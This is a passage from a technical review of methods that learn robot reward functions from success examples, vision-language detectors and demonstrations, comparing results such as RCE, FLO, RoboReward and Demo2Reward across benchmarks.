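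A sample-complexity bound states how much experience an algorithm needs to get within a chosen error of the best policy. Bounds exist for the special case of a single success state, where the agent only has to reach a known goal. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for a finite environment where each action has at most two possible results:

$$N \propto \frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

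Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the return. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000. With 1,000 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $4 \times 10^{11}$ samples before multiplying by the unstated constant, far more than any robot could collect. The bound also assumes the reward is known, but several success examples don't determine the reward.

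*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) proves that certain shaped rewards, combined with exploration of unfamiliar states, reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. Applying this result to success examples would require showing that a learned classifier produces such a reward.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats finding a success and learning from it as separate problems. In a toy chain whose size depends on $n_1$ and $n_2$, an agent with an exploration bonus finds the success in one run of $n_1+n_2+2$ steps. It needs $n_1$ successful runs for the information to travel back along the chain, which takes $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ steps in total. Adding a learned shaping reward reduces the total to at most $n_1+n_2+2$ steps. With $n_1 = n_2 = 10$, that is at most 22 steps instead of 220. The shaping reward in this analysis comes from the environment's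 own reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to success examples.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) derive a sample complexity of $O(n^2\log(nk))$ for inferring a reward from behaviour, with $n$ states and $k$ actions. They start from an optimal policy, which shows what to do in every state, whereas success examples show only where to end up.

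Neither these results nor the theorems behind the methods bound how many success examples and environment steps an agent needs when it has only examples. MURAL's theorem gives the value of a reward in the tabular setting, RCE's proofs assume that the data already exist, and the visitation-matching theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't bound the time needed to find it.

A general bound would need some assumption about how states are related. Suppose 1,000 identical corridors lead from a hall, only one ends at the goal, and the descriptions of the rooms don't show which corridor each room is in. A success example lets the agent recognise the goal on arrival, but so does a sparse reward, and with either one the agent must still try about 500 corridors on average. The example reduces the search only if states along the way resemble the goal in some respect, as neighbouring positions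 do in MURAL's unshuffled maze.

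## Success classifiers for new tasks from a few examples

The resemblances that matter depend on the task, and a few success examples may not be enough to identify them. Suppose a user puts a fork to the right of a plate and takes five pictures. If the robot's arm is equally likely to be on either side, it will be on the same side in all five about one time in 16. In that case, a classifier trained only on those pictures could use the arm's position as easily as the fork's to identify success.

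Earlier tasks can provide information that a few examples lack. If the arm's position never affected success in a hundred other arrangement tasks, it probably doesn't matter in the next one. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a method called FLO (few-shot learning of objectives). Like MURAL, FLO uses meta-learning, but across tasks rather than within one.

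### Learning to learn from successes alone

FLO needs a collection of training tasks, each with labelled successes and failures. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task $i$ and draw a few of its successes, $\mathcal D_i^+$.
2. Set aside other examples from the same task, both successes and failures, as a test set $\mathcal D_i^{\text{test}}$.
3. Starting from shared weights $\theta$, take a gradient step that lowers the classifier's loss on the few successes.
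4. Measure the adapted classifier's loss on the test set, and change $\theta$ to lower it.

With $f$ for the classifier, $o$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\mathcal L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ for the step size, the third step gives the adapted weights

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{o \in \mathcal D_i^+} \mathcal L\big(1, f(o;\theta)\big)$$

and the fourth works towards

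$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{(o,y) \in \mathcal D_i^{\text{test}}} \mathcal L\big(y, f(o;\theta_i')\big)$$

For a new task, the user supplies a few successes and the algorithm runs only the third step.

A classifier that returned 1 for every image would have no loss in the third step. The fourth step rules this out because the test set also contains failures. The network can't memorise the failures, since a picture of the fork to the right of the plate is a success for one training task and a failure for another. In the robot experiment, each task had about 25 successes and 45 failures. With five successes set aside, a classifier that gave every image the same score would have its lowest average loss, 0.62, with a score of 0.31. One that used the five successes to return 0.9 for other successes and 0.1 for failures would have an average loss of 0.11.

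A small example shows how the network can reject failures that the user never supplied. Let $r$ be 1 if the fork is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let $a$ be 1 if the arm is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The classifier's score is $\sigma(w_r r + w_a a)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 1. If all five pictures have $r = a = 1$, the gradient step raises both weights to 2.5. A failure with the arm on the left and a success with the arm on the right then both score 0.5.

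If earlier tasks have trained the network to shrink the arm's signal, so that $a$ is 0.1 or −0.1, the same step raises $w_r$ to 2.5 and $w_a$ to only 0.25. The success then scores 0.92 and the failure 0.08. Raising the score for a fork on the right lowers it for a fork on the left, although the user never showed one there.

### Arranging objects, shaping ropes and finding targets

Xie and colleagues tested FLO with five success images per new task. They compared it with two simpler rewards based on the distance to the nearest of the five images, measured either in pixels or between compressed versions of the images.

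| | Object arrangement (physical robot) | Rope shaping (simulated) | Navigation (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 122 | 360 | 100 |
| Distinct training images | 5,490 | 11,800 | 10,200 |
| Test tasks | 20 | 30 | 9 |

In the navigation tasks, the agent had to find a particular object in a 3D room. It succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials with FLO, 33.0% with pixel distance and 44.0% with compressed images. In the rope tasks, the median distance from the target shape was 0.27 with FLO, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.59 with compressed images. It was 0.16 with a reward computed from the rope's true position.

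The physical robot predicted the video that each candidate movement would produce, and FLO scored the predictions. Scores below a threshold, chosen on separate validation tasks, were set to zero to limit the effect of false successes. FLO did substantially better than the distance measures, which tended to reward matching the arm's position in the example. The researchers attribute about half of FLO's failures on single arrangements to the planner, and estimate that the planner could have solved at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable reward. These figures imply a success rate of roughly 70%.

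In most of the rope tasks that went badly, reinforcement learning had maximised the learned reward, so the policy was exploiting errors in the classifier. Frozen classifiers have this weakness even when they use knowledge from other tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest also retraining the classifier, as VICE does.

The test tasks also stayed close to the training tasks. The robot had to arrange unfamiliar objects, but always by their position relative to one another, and the navigation tests used familiar objects in new combinations. Even so, unfamiliar objects lying around were the most common cause of failure on the robot.

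Xie and colleagues don't expect FLO to help with tasks that share no structure with the training set, and the small example suggests it could make results worse. Suppose the new task is to move the arm to the left, and the fork is on the right in three of the five pictures. With the arm's signal shrunk to a tenth, a success with the fork on the left scores 0.38, while a failure with the fork on the right scores 0.62. The experiments included no task of this kind.

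### Matching a robot's video to a person's

A wider range of training tasks would make such surprises rarer, but collecting robot data for each one is slow. Videos of people are plentiful, and some collections already have labels for the action. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a model called DVD on clips of people and robots. It takes two clips and estimates the probability $R$ that they show the same task. For a clip $d$, a second clip $d^+$ of the same task and a clip $d^-$ of a different one, the loss is

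$$-\log R(d, d^+) - \log\big(1 - R(d, d^-)\big)$$

Clips of other tasks serve as negative examples, so nobody has to film failures. For a new task, the user supplies one video of a person doing it, and DVD's weights stay the same. The robot predicts a video of the outcome for each of many possible movements and carries out the movement whose video best matches the person's.

Unlike a success example, a video can specify a task that depends on more than the end state. Whether a box has moved to the left, for example, depends on where it started.

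The table gives success rates on new tasks in simulation and successes out of 20 on a physical arm in a new scene. The arm's familiar task was closing a door, and its new task was pushing a tissue box to the left.

| Training data | New tasks, simulation | Familiar task, robot | New task, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Robot clips only | 33% | 5 | 6 |
| Robot clips and 6 human tasks | 44% | 13 | 14 |
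| Robot clips and 9 human tasks | 55% | 9 | 11 |
| Robot clips and 12 human tasks | 46% | 10 | 9 |

Human videos helped, but adding more tasks did not steadily improve the results. The best number of tasks also differed between the simulation and the robot, so a user couldn't easily choose it in advance. The target tasks were new only in a limited sense, because the part of the network that processes video had already trained on all 174 actions in the human dataset, which include the simulated target actions. Chen and colleagues tested only coarse movements, so these results don't show whether DVD could tell a closed drawer from one left open by a centimetre.

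### Describing the task in words

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, let the user replace the video with a sentence. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one such model, Flamingo, to answer questions about whether the agent in a video clip had completed a named task. For a new task, the user only has to change the question.

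The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. In a simulated house, with about 547,000 labelled trajectories for training, Flamingo reached 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks, and a detector designed for that environment reached 80.6%. On unseen tasks, Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the other detector to 49.9%. Human raters reach about 88%.

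An accuracy of 59.3% is too low for a useful reward. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures, only 14% of the attempts it accepts are real successes.

Du and colleagues also tried giving Flamingo a few examples without fine-tuning. On first-person videos of everyday activities, its accuracy was 50% with no examples and 52% with four, compared with 62% after fine-tuning on that kind of video. They concluded that few-shot performance was not yet good enough. But Flamingo had only 3 billion parameters, and newer models may make better use of examples.

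Pretraining gave a clearer benefit when the camera view changed. On six tasks in which a robot inserted or removed gears, separate classifiers for each task were 97% to 99% accurate with the original camera, and the pretrained Flamingo model was 82% to 96% accurate. With a camera on the other side, accuracy fell to between 51% and 86% for the separate classifiers and to between 76% and 91% for Flamingo.

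The researchers then used Flamingo to select successful demonstrations for a policy to imitate. These policies succeeded 55% to 75% of the time on the six gear tasks. In a harder test with the large gear, the success rate was 30%, compared with 33% when a task-specific classifier selected the demonstrations. As with the offline methods that copy stored actions, the detector's errors do less harm here than in online reinforcement learning. The gear tasks were also familiar, so these results provide no evidence about unseen tasks.

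### General reward models for robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested reinforcement learning on tasks that their model had not seen. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, on 45,072 scored episodes from many kinds of robot. The user supplies only a description of the task, and the model gives each finished attempt a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

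Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failed examples from them. They paired a video with a different instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also ended videos before the task was finished. Without these failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. As in FLO, the same images have different labels in different tasks, and the model learns from this what to reject.

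On recorded episodes whose original task descriptions were absent from training, the larger model had an average error of 0.665 points, compared with 0.892 for Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning. The best of the other models tested, GPT-5 mini, had an error of 0.691. RoboReward's accuracy varied widely, though, with an error of 1.394 on data from one two-armed robot. The average also doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low, which matters because a policy can exploit a near miss that scores 5, while a success that scores 4 only slows learning.

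For the policy tests, Lee and colleagues started with a policy that occasionally succeeded and improved it on a physical arm. Success rates are from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person labelling each attempt | 75% | 90% |

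RoboReward clearly provided a useful reward from text alone. The gap between it and the person is less certain, since 20 trials are too few to reliably distinguish 80% from 90%, or even 50% from 75%. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained with it, though that test covered only three tasks.

Other general models learn from more data or require more from the user. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on over a million trajectories. It also learns to tell which of two attempts is better, so it can use failures that nobody has scored. In their experiments, policies succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often with Robometer as with the best alternative. Like RoboReward, Robometer can work from text alone.

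For a set of simulated tests, *Event2Reward* (2026) adapted both Robometer and its own model with 200 trajectories per group of ten tasks, of which 28 to 61 were failures. It also adapted Robo-Dopamine with one demonstration per task, whose last frame served as the goal image. That frame is a success example, but Robo-Dopamine also trains on the rest of the demonstration. *ProcVLM* (2026) shows cases both with no adaptation and with fine-tuning on a single successful demonstration.

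### Examples as calibration

A general model may recognise a task and still be too lenient to serve as a reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task, using an unadapted vision-language model's judgements as the reward. The policy collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model's weights alone and uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the wording of the question. A person labels when each demonstration reaches success, and the algorithm cuts it into clips that end at every time step. A second model looks at the first model's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the algorithm keeps if it raises

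$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The true negative rate is the share of unsolved clips that the model rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of solved clips that it accepts. With these weights, raising the true negative rate by one percentage point counts as much as raising the true positive rate from 0 to 100%.

On a can-moving task, the classifier with the original instruction accepted every solved clip and 26.1% of the unsolved ones, scoring 0.749. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the solved clips and none of the unsolved ones, scoring 1.007. Always answering "no" would score almost as high, at 1.000, so Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times and keep the best result. Each run takes 1.5 to 4 hours. The accuracy figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so they probably overstate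 how well the instruction works on new attempts.

The policy results are better evidence. On four Meta-World tasks, Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% over the other vision-language rewards, and on one task it came close to the true reward. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, it matched a hand-written success test in three training runs. In these experiments, the demonstrations helped train the policies as well as adjust the reward.

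RoboReward never produced a successful policy on the four Meta-World tasks, despite its results on Lee and colleagues' robot. It was trained on video of real robots, and simulated images may be too different from that video. A user who relied on text alone would have had no warning of the failure before training the policy.

Some of the instructions that Demo2Reward found described the scene incorrectly. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. The demonstrations therefore corrected for the model's errors as well as clarifying what the user wanted.

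Success examples alone can reveal that a model misses real successes, but not that it accepts failures, because a model that accepts everything would pass the same test. Demo2Reward can reduce false successes because its demonstrations also contain frames in which the task is unsolved. A user with only photographs of open drawers would have to add some failures, perhaps from the robot's first attempts. Having few photographs also makes the test less precise. If a model accepts ten out of ten independent success examples, its true acceptance rate for successes could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence).

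When a task is easy to describe and resembles the training data, pretrained models can already provide the reward without success examples. The examples are then more useful for checking and adjusting the model before a policy starts to exploit its errors. That use still needs a direct test, since Demo2Reward relied on whole demonstrations. Examples are also still the more natural way to specify a result that is hard to describe, such as the exact curve of a rope.

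## Measured comparisons with engineered rewards and demonstrations

Someone who wants a robot to open a drawer can photograph open drawers, write a reward formula, record demonstrations or describe the task to a pretrained model. To find out which works best, researchers have to change the supervision and keep everything else the same, but in most published comparisons they have done this only partly.

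### What a fair comparison holds constant

Human effort is the hardest thing to equalise in these comparisons. An agent trained on Meta-World's rewards benefits from the work of designers who wrote 50 formulas after an earlier set fell short, and comparisons rarely include that work. Success examples are also easy to produce in a simulator, where a program can set the drawer to any position. But that program also has access to the drawer's position, so it could compute a reward. The saving in effort therefore matters mainly on physical robots, where someone has to either measure the drawer's position or photograph the drawer.

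The count of environment steps should include those used to collect the reward model's training data. If one method uses 1,600 recorded attempts to train its reward model and then 6,400 more for practice, a method that gets only the 6,400 has 20% less experience. Stopping training early can also change the result, because a method that learns slowly but ends up better will still be behind.

The methods being compared also have to use the same policy learner. Konyushkova and colleagues found that one offline algorithm learned almost nothing from rewards that another used to learn good policies.

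Success examples may contain information beyond the outcome. Meta-World's reward formula for the drawer task has one term for the handle's distance from its target and another for the gripper's distance from the handle. If the gripper is on the handle in every success example, the examples provide information about both distances.

### The RCE benchmark

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on five Meta-World tasks and two tasks with a simulated hand, using 200 success examples for each. They also tested it on three tasks with camera images. They ran every method five times.

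| Task | Success examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Drawer open, gripper on the handle | Distance the drawer opened |
| Push a puck | Puck in the target area, gripper touching it | Distance the puck moved towards the goal |
| Lift an object | Object in the air, inside the gripper | Height at the last step |
| Close a box | Lid on the box, lid handle inside the gripper | Horizontal distance the lid moved towards the box |
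| Move an object between bins | Object in the target bin, inside the gripper | Horizontal distance the object moved towards the target |
| Open a door or hammer a nail (hand) | States from the end of demonstrations | The task's standard reward |
| Reach an object of varying position or size (images) | Gripper at the object | Distance the gripper moved towards the object |
| Clear an object off the table (images) | Object deleted, gripper in a random place | 1 if the object is out of sight |

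The comparison included VICE, discriminator-actor-critic, SQIL and two classifiers with positive-unlabeled losses, one from ORIL and one from PURL. For some of these methods, the researchers also tested a version that froze the classifier before the policy started to learn.

RCE had the best results on all ten tasks. Only RCE made any progress on moving an object between bins and on hammering. SQIL came closest on the seven tasks with coordinates, but it made progress only on the two easiest, where it learned more slowly than RCE and reached a lower score. With images, every method made some progress at reaching, but only RCE learned to clear the table.

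The scores measure progress, not task completion. An arm that carries the lid over the box but never lowers it gets full marks, because only horizontal movement counts. The image-based reaching tasks were also fairly easy, because the object's random position varied only within a square about 4 cm wide.

In most of the tasks, the gripper's position in the examples gives the agent a hint about how to act. The clearing task is the exception because the gripper's position in its examples is random, so RCE's success there is better evidence that it can learn from outcomes alone, although this is only one task.

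The researchers set up the competing methods themselves. They built RCE and SQIL on one implementation of soft actor-critic, and the classifier methods on the code published with discriminator-actor-critic, so the methods may have differed in their policy learners as well as their rewards. Their version of VICE used a classifier that took only states as input. All the methods could solve a simple reaching task, so the code worked, but its settings may not have suited harder tasks.

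The settings for the positive-unlabeled methods look particularly unfavourable. Both methods used a class prior of 0.5, which came from work with whole demonstrations and is far too high for an agent that has not yet solved the task. RCE, by contrast, was adjusted specifically for the bin task.

They also chose the tasks partly for difficulty, looking for the hardest ones that RCE or any competing method could learn. This choice would favour RCE if they had tuned it more than the other methods.

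None of the agents trained on an engineered reward. The researchers used the tasks' reward functions only to score the results, so the benchmark compares ways of learning from success examples. It can't show whether success examples work better than an engineered reward.

### How many examples, and which states

When the researchers reduced the number of examples, RCE did about as well with 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and 1 for opening the drawer as it did with the full 200. Reaching needed the most examples even though it is the easiest of the three movements. One example may be enough for the drawer because it moves along a single line, so any picture of it open shows which way to pull. These results are averages over five runs, and the graph doesn't show the spread between runs.

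RCE did badly with states from whole demonstrations. SQIL also did worse with them than with success examples, even though it was designed for demonstrations.

For example, suppose that 40% of the steps in the demonstrations are spent approaching the drawer, 40% gripping the handle and 20% with the drawer open, while the shares in the agent's buffer are 85%, 10% and 5%. The density ratio is then 0.47 for approaching and 4 for both gripping and opening. The agent gets the same reward per step for holding the handle as for having the drawer open, and it reaches the handle sooner, so the reward gives it little incentive to pull. With success examples alone, the ratio is 20 for the open drawer and zero for everything else.

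If the agent stays at the handle, that state becomes more common in its data and the state's ratio falls, which makes pulling worthwhile again. But the ratios level out once the agent divides its time among states as the demonstrations do, with the drawer open only a fifth of the time. That is the right target for imitation, but example-based control aims to have the drawer open as early and for as long as possible.

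Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that SQIL may be solving a version of example-based control. Another explanation is that their implementation of SQIL lacked information the method normally has. They built it on RCE's code, which draws the action for each example from the current policy, so it apparently never received the demonstrators' actions. Those actions would have shown the agent that it should pull once it had the handle.

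The poor score of their modified C-learning on the pushing task was what prompted the researchers to design RCE.

### Later tests by other researchers

Later papers only partly support RCE's lead. SQIL outperformed it in tests by Ablett and colleagues, which included some tasks from the original benchmark. Hatch and colleagues left both methods out of their offline comparison, saying that nobody had adapted them to fixed datasets, but Ma and colleagues had already tested RCE with an offline algorithm.

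VICE has had mixed results too, including failures in the DisCo RL tests and in MURAL's mazes. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* discusses VICE and MURAL and claims to outperform such methods, but lists neither among its baselines.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies more often keep the policy learner fixed and change only the reward. Gumbsch and colleagues did this when they compared Demo2Reward, which uses a few demonstrations to improve a vision-language model's instructions, with the simulator's true success signal, giving each reward only at the end of an episode.

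Even with the true signal, success rates on the four Meta-World tasks peaked at around 60% to 80% and then declined slightly. Demo2Reward came close to these rates on pushing a coffee mug but fell short on most of the other simulated tasks. The true signal gave no credit for progress, and neither did the hand-written test that Demo2Reward matched on the physical robot. The study therefore shows that a learned detector can sometimes replace a success test, but it doesn't compare the detector with a carefully shaped reward.

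Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested how much a success image helps a general vision-language model judge success. On images from a faucet-closing task, the model was correct 42% of the time without reference images and 100% with them. This is only one task, but it suggests that an example of success can still be useful when the model already has a description in words.

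Their method, VLMeg, creates a new success image for every episode:

1. The researchers fine-tune a video generator on three to five recorded successes.
2. At the start of an episode, the generator receives the current camera image and produces a video of the task being solved from there.
3. An image encoder compares each of the robot's observations with the last part of that video. If none is similar enough, the episode gets no success reward.
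4. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the closest observation, the first image of the episode and the last image of the generated video, and judges whether the task is solved.

Liu and colleagues compared VLMeg with four general reward models: RoboReward, Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and VLAC, which estimates progress between two images. They also fine-tuned Robo-Dopamine on the recordings VLMeg used. VLMeg had the highest success rate on all 12 Meta-World tasks, with 300,000 steps of training from scratch on most of them. On three tasks with a physical robot arm, VLMeg learned steadily, while RoboReward did not reliably distinguish near misses from successes.

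Much of this advantage may come from other parts of the method. VLMeg also rewards the agent at every step for following the generated video, which the general models did not do. When the researchers removed this reward, the agent explored too inefficiently. When they kept it and removed the success judgement, the agent could earn a high reward by copying the arm's movement without moving the object. Robometer also used a different policy learner from the others. VLMeg trains on whole videos of the task, so its supervision is closer to a demonstration than to success examples.

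*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* includes one of the more controlled comparisons, in which only the reward changed and the policy, algorithm and number of episodes stayed the same. Besides the rewards described earlier, the comparison included Robometer, which lowered the success rate on the longest tasks by 13.8 percentage points. The learned success probability had the benefit of 1,600 extra attempts with outcome labels, while the step-counting reward is a simple formula with nothing specific to the task.

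Success visitation matching also relies on outcome labels. Its tests included a version of GAIL that took its positive examples only from successes in the first 20 episodes and added the outcome reward. This version did worse than the full method, which kept adding new successes. A user's success examples are also fixed, although the positives in this test were whole successful attempts. With $\pi_0$, a large pretrained policy, the full method needed about half as many steps as the outcome reward alone to reach 90% success on four tasks.

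Learned rewards don't always make such a large difference. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a learned progress reward to the simulator's true success reward, again with $\pi_0$. The paper describes the results as competitive with or better than those from the true reward alone.

Demonstrations may also need an engineered reward to be useful. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) tested two methods that combine demonstration data with reinforcement learning, AMP and DAPG. Neither learned the task with a sparse reward. With a hand-designed dense reward, AMP succeeded 19% of the time and DAPG 38%. The researchers suspect that both methods failed with the sparse reward because their type of algorithm tends to do poorly with such rewards.

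### Results side by side

The results in this table come from different tasks and use different measures, so the comparisons are only meaningful within a row.

| Study | Supervision compared | Examples or other data | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | VICE and the true sparse reward | 500–10,000 success states | About 10 million steps on the larger tasks | VICE finished closer to the goal on two of three tasks |
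| Eysenbach and colleagues | RCE and other methods that use success examples | 200 success states per task | Five runs per method | RCE best on all tasks |
| Ablett and colleagues | VPACE, SQIL and RCE | 200 success states per main or simpler task | Five runs per method | VPACE best, SQIL ahead of RCE |
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Classifier reward with human corrections, and imitation | About 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, 20–30 demonstrations | 1–2.5 hours for most tasks | 100% against an average of 49.7% |
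| Gumbsch and colleagues | Vision-language detector and a true success test | 3 demonstrations in simulation, 10 on the robot | 3 to 10 runs | Equal on the robot, mostly behind in simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | VLMeg and general reward models | 3–5 videos per task | 300,000 steps for most tasks | VLMeg best on all 12 simulated tasks |
| *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* | Learned success probability, step counting, plain success reward and Robometer | 1,600 labelled attempts | 6,400 episodes | Changes of +10.8, +2.2, −1.4 and −13.8 points on the longest tasks |
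| *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* | Learned dense reward and plain outcome reward | 20 initial episodes, then a label for every episode | 200,000 steps on the kitchen tasks | Dense reward faster or better on most tasks |

Methods tend to do best in their own developers' papers. RCE, RoboReward and Robometer each did well in their original tests and worse in tests by other groups. Developers know how to tune their own methods, and they choose the tasks, so a result from another group deserves more weight.

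### Where engineered rewards and demonstrations still do better

A correct reward usually outperforms methods that learn from examples when the agent succeeds often enough to learn from that reward. The true reward beat VICE in the small maze and with the simulated three-fingered hand. It also beat Demo2Reward on most simulated tasks, where demonstrations had already taught the policy roughly what to do. A sparse reward loses this advantage when success is rare, as it did against VICE on the pushing task and against VPACE on the hardest block tasks.

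Demonstrations help most when the agent is unlikely to find the solution alone. HIL-SERL needed human data even though it had a working classifier. In one benchmark, GAIL performed as well as success visitation matching, using demonstrations and no outcome labels. A person who can easily steer the robot through the task may therefore gain little from providing examples of successful outcomes instead of full demonstrations.

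None of the studies in the table compares success examples, a carefully engineered reward and demonstrations on the same task, with the same learner and equal preparation time for each. Users have to choose between these options. A direct test could use a physical drawer and give different people an hour each to photograph it for success examples, write and debug a reward, or record demonstrations. Every robot would then practise for the same number of hours with the same algorithm. Some of the people would need to be new to robots, since success examples are supposed to help beginners most.

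Researchers also need to test RCE and VPACE against general reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer. The published comparisons for these methods come from separate experiments, so they can't show how much 50 photographs add to a one-sentence description of the task.
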